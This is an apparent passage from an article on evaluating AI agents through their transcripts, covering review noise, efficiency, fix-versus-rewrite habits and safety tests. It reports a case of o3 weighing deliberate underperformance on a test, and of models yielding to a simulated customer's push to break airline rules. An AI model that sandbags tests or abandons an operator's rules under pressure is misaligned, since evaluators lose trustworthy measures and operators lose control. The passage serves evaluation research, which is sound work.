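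The reviews were noisy. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. With about 60 changes per model, chance could produce a gap of up to about 18 points between two models' acceptance rates. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) nevertheless gave 15% of the weight in its index to a coding test with a similar criterion, whether a maintainer would merge the change.

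### Ability, setting or style

If two models differ in cost or time and changing a setting removes the difference, the setting caused it. To check, an evaluator can run both models in the same software at several effort levels and find the fewest tokens each needs to reach a given pass rate. If one model needs fewer tokens at every pass rate, it is more efficient at these tasks. Finding out whether it can also do harder tasks requires testing it on them.

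Differences in style are poor evidence of ability. The transcript study predicted ability from text features such as length and number of tool calls, which worked fairly well in coding. But when reasoning models arrived in early 2025 and wrote in a new way, the method's squared error in mathematics reached 578, against 3.4 for the baseline.

How agents respond to failing code is more informative. When code failed on CORE-Bench, agents that fixed the cause succeeded in 95% of runs, while agents that abandoned the original code and rewrote it succeeded in 68%. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, so differences in task difficulty don't explain it. An agent that often passes by rewriting is therefore probably less dependable than its pass rate suggests. The habit may come from the agent's tools rather than its model, though, since the share of direct fixes ranged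 from 49% with one set of tools to 82% with another.

### Safety tests that every model passes

Nobody knows yet whether pairwise judging works on safety tests. The transcript study included none, and its cybersecurity items measured whether models could solve hacking challenges, not whether they would refuse to. The method seems unlikely to work on tests made of single harmful requests, because a safe reply is often a short refusal. In science, where transcripts are also short, the method failed once every model passed. It looks more promising for long agent tasks.

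*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test before it answered honestly. A pass mark can't distinguish this run from one in which the model never considered underperforming. But a single case doesn't show that such reasoning predicts unsafe actions on harder tests.

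They also compared models on an airline customer-service test, using 13 tasks in which a simulated customer pushes for an exception to the rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores for passing the same task five times in a row. This shows that transcripts can separate models with similar scores, but because the comparison also included failed runs, it doesn't show that transcripts of passed tasks alone can.

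A direct test would copy the design of the transcript study. Researchers would take safe transcripts from an easy safety test, ask a judge which model is safer, and compare the judge's answers with attack success rates on a harder test. In the meantime, evaluators can search safe runs for specific warning signs, such as an attempt to open a restricted file. Kirgis and colleagues advise that searches for rare incidents should miss as few as possible, since people can check the few flagged cases by hand.
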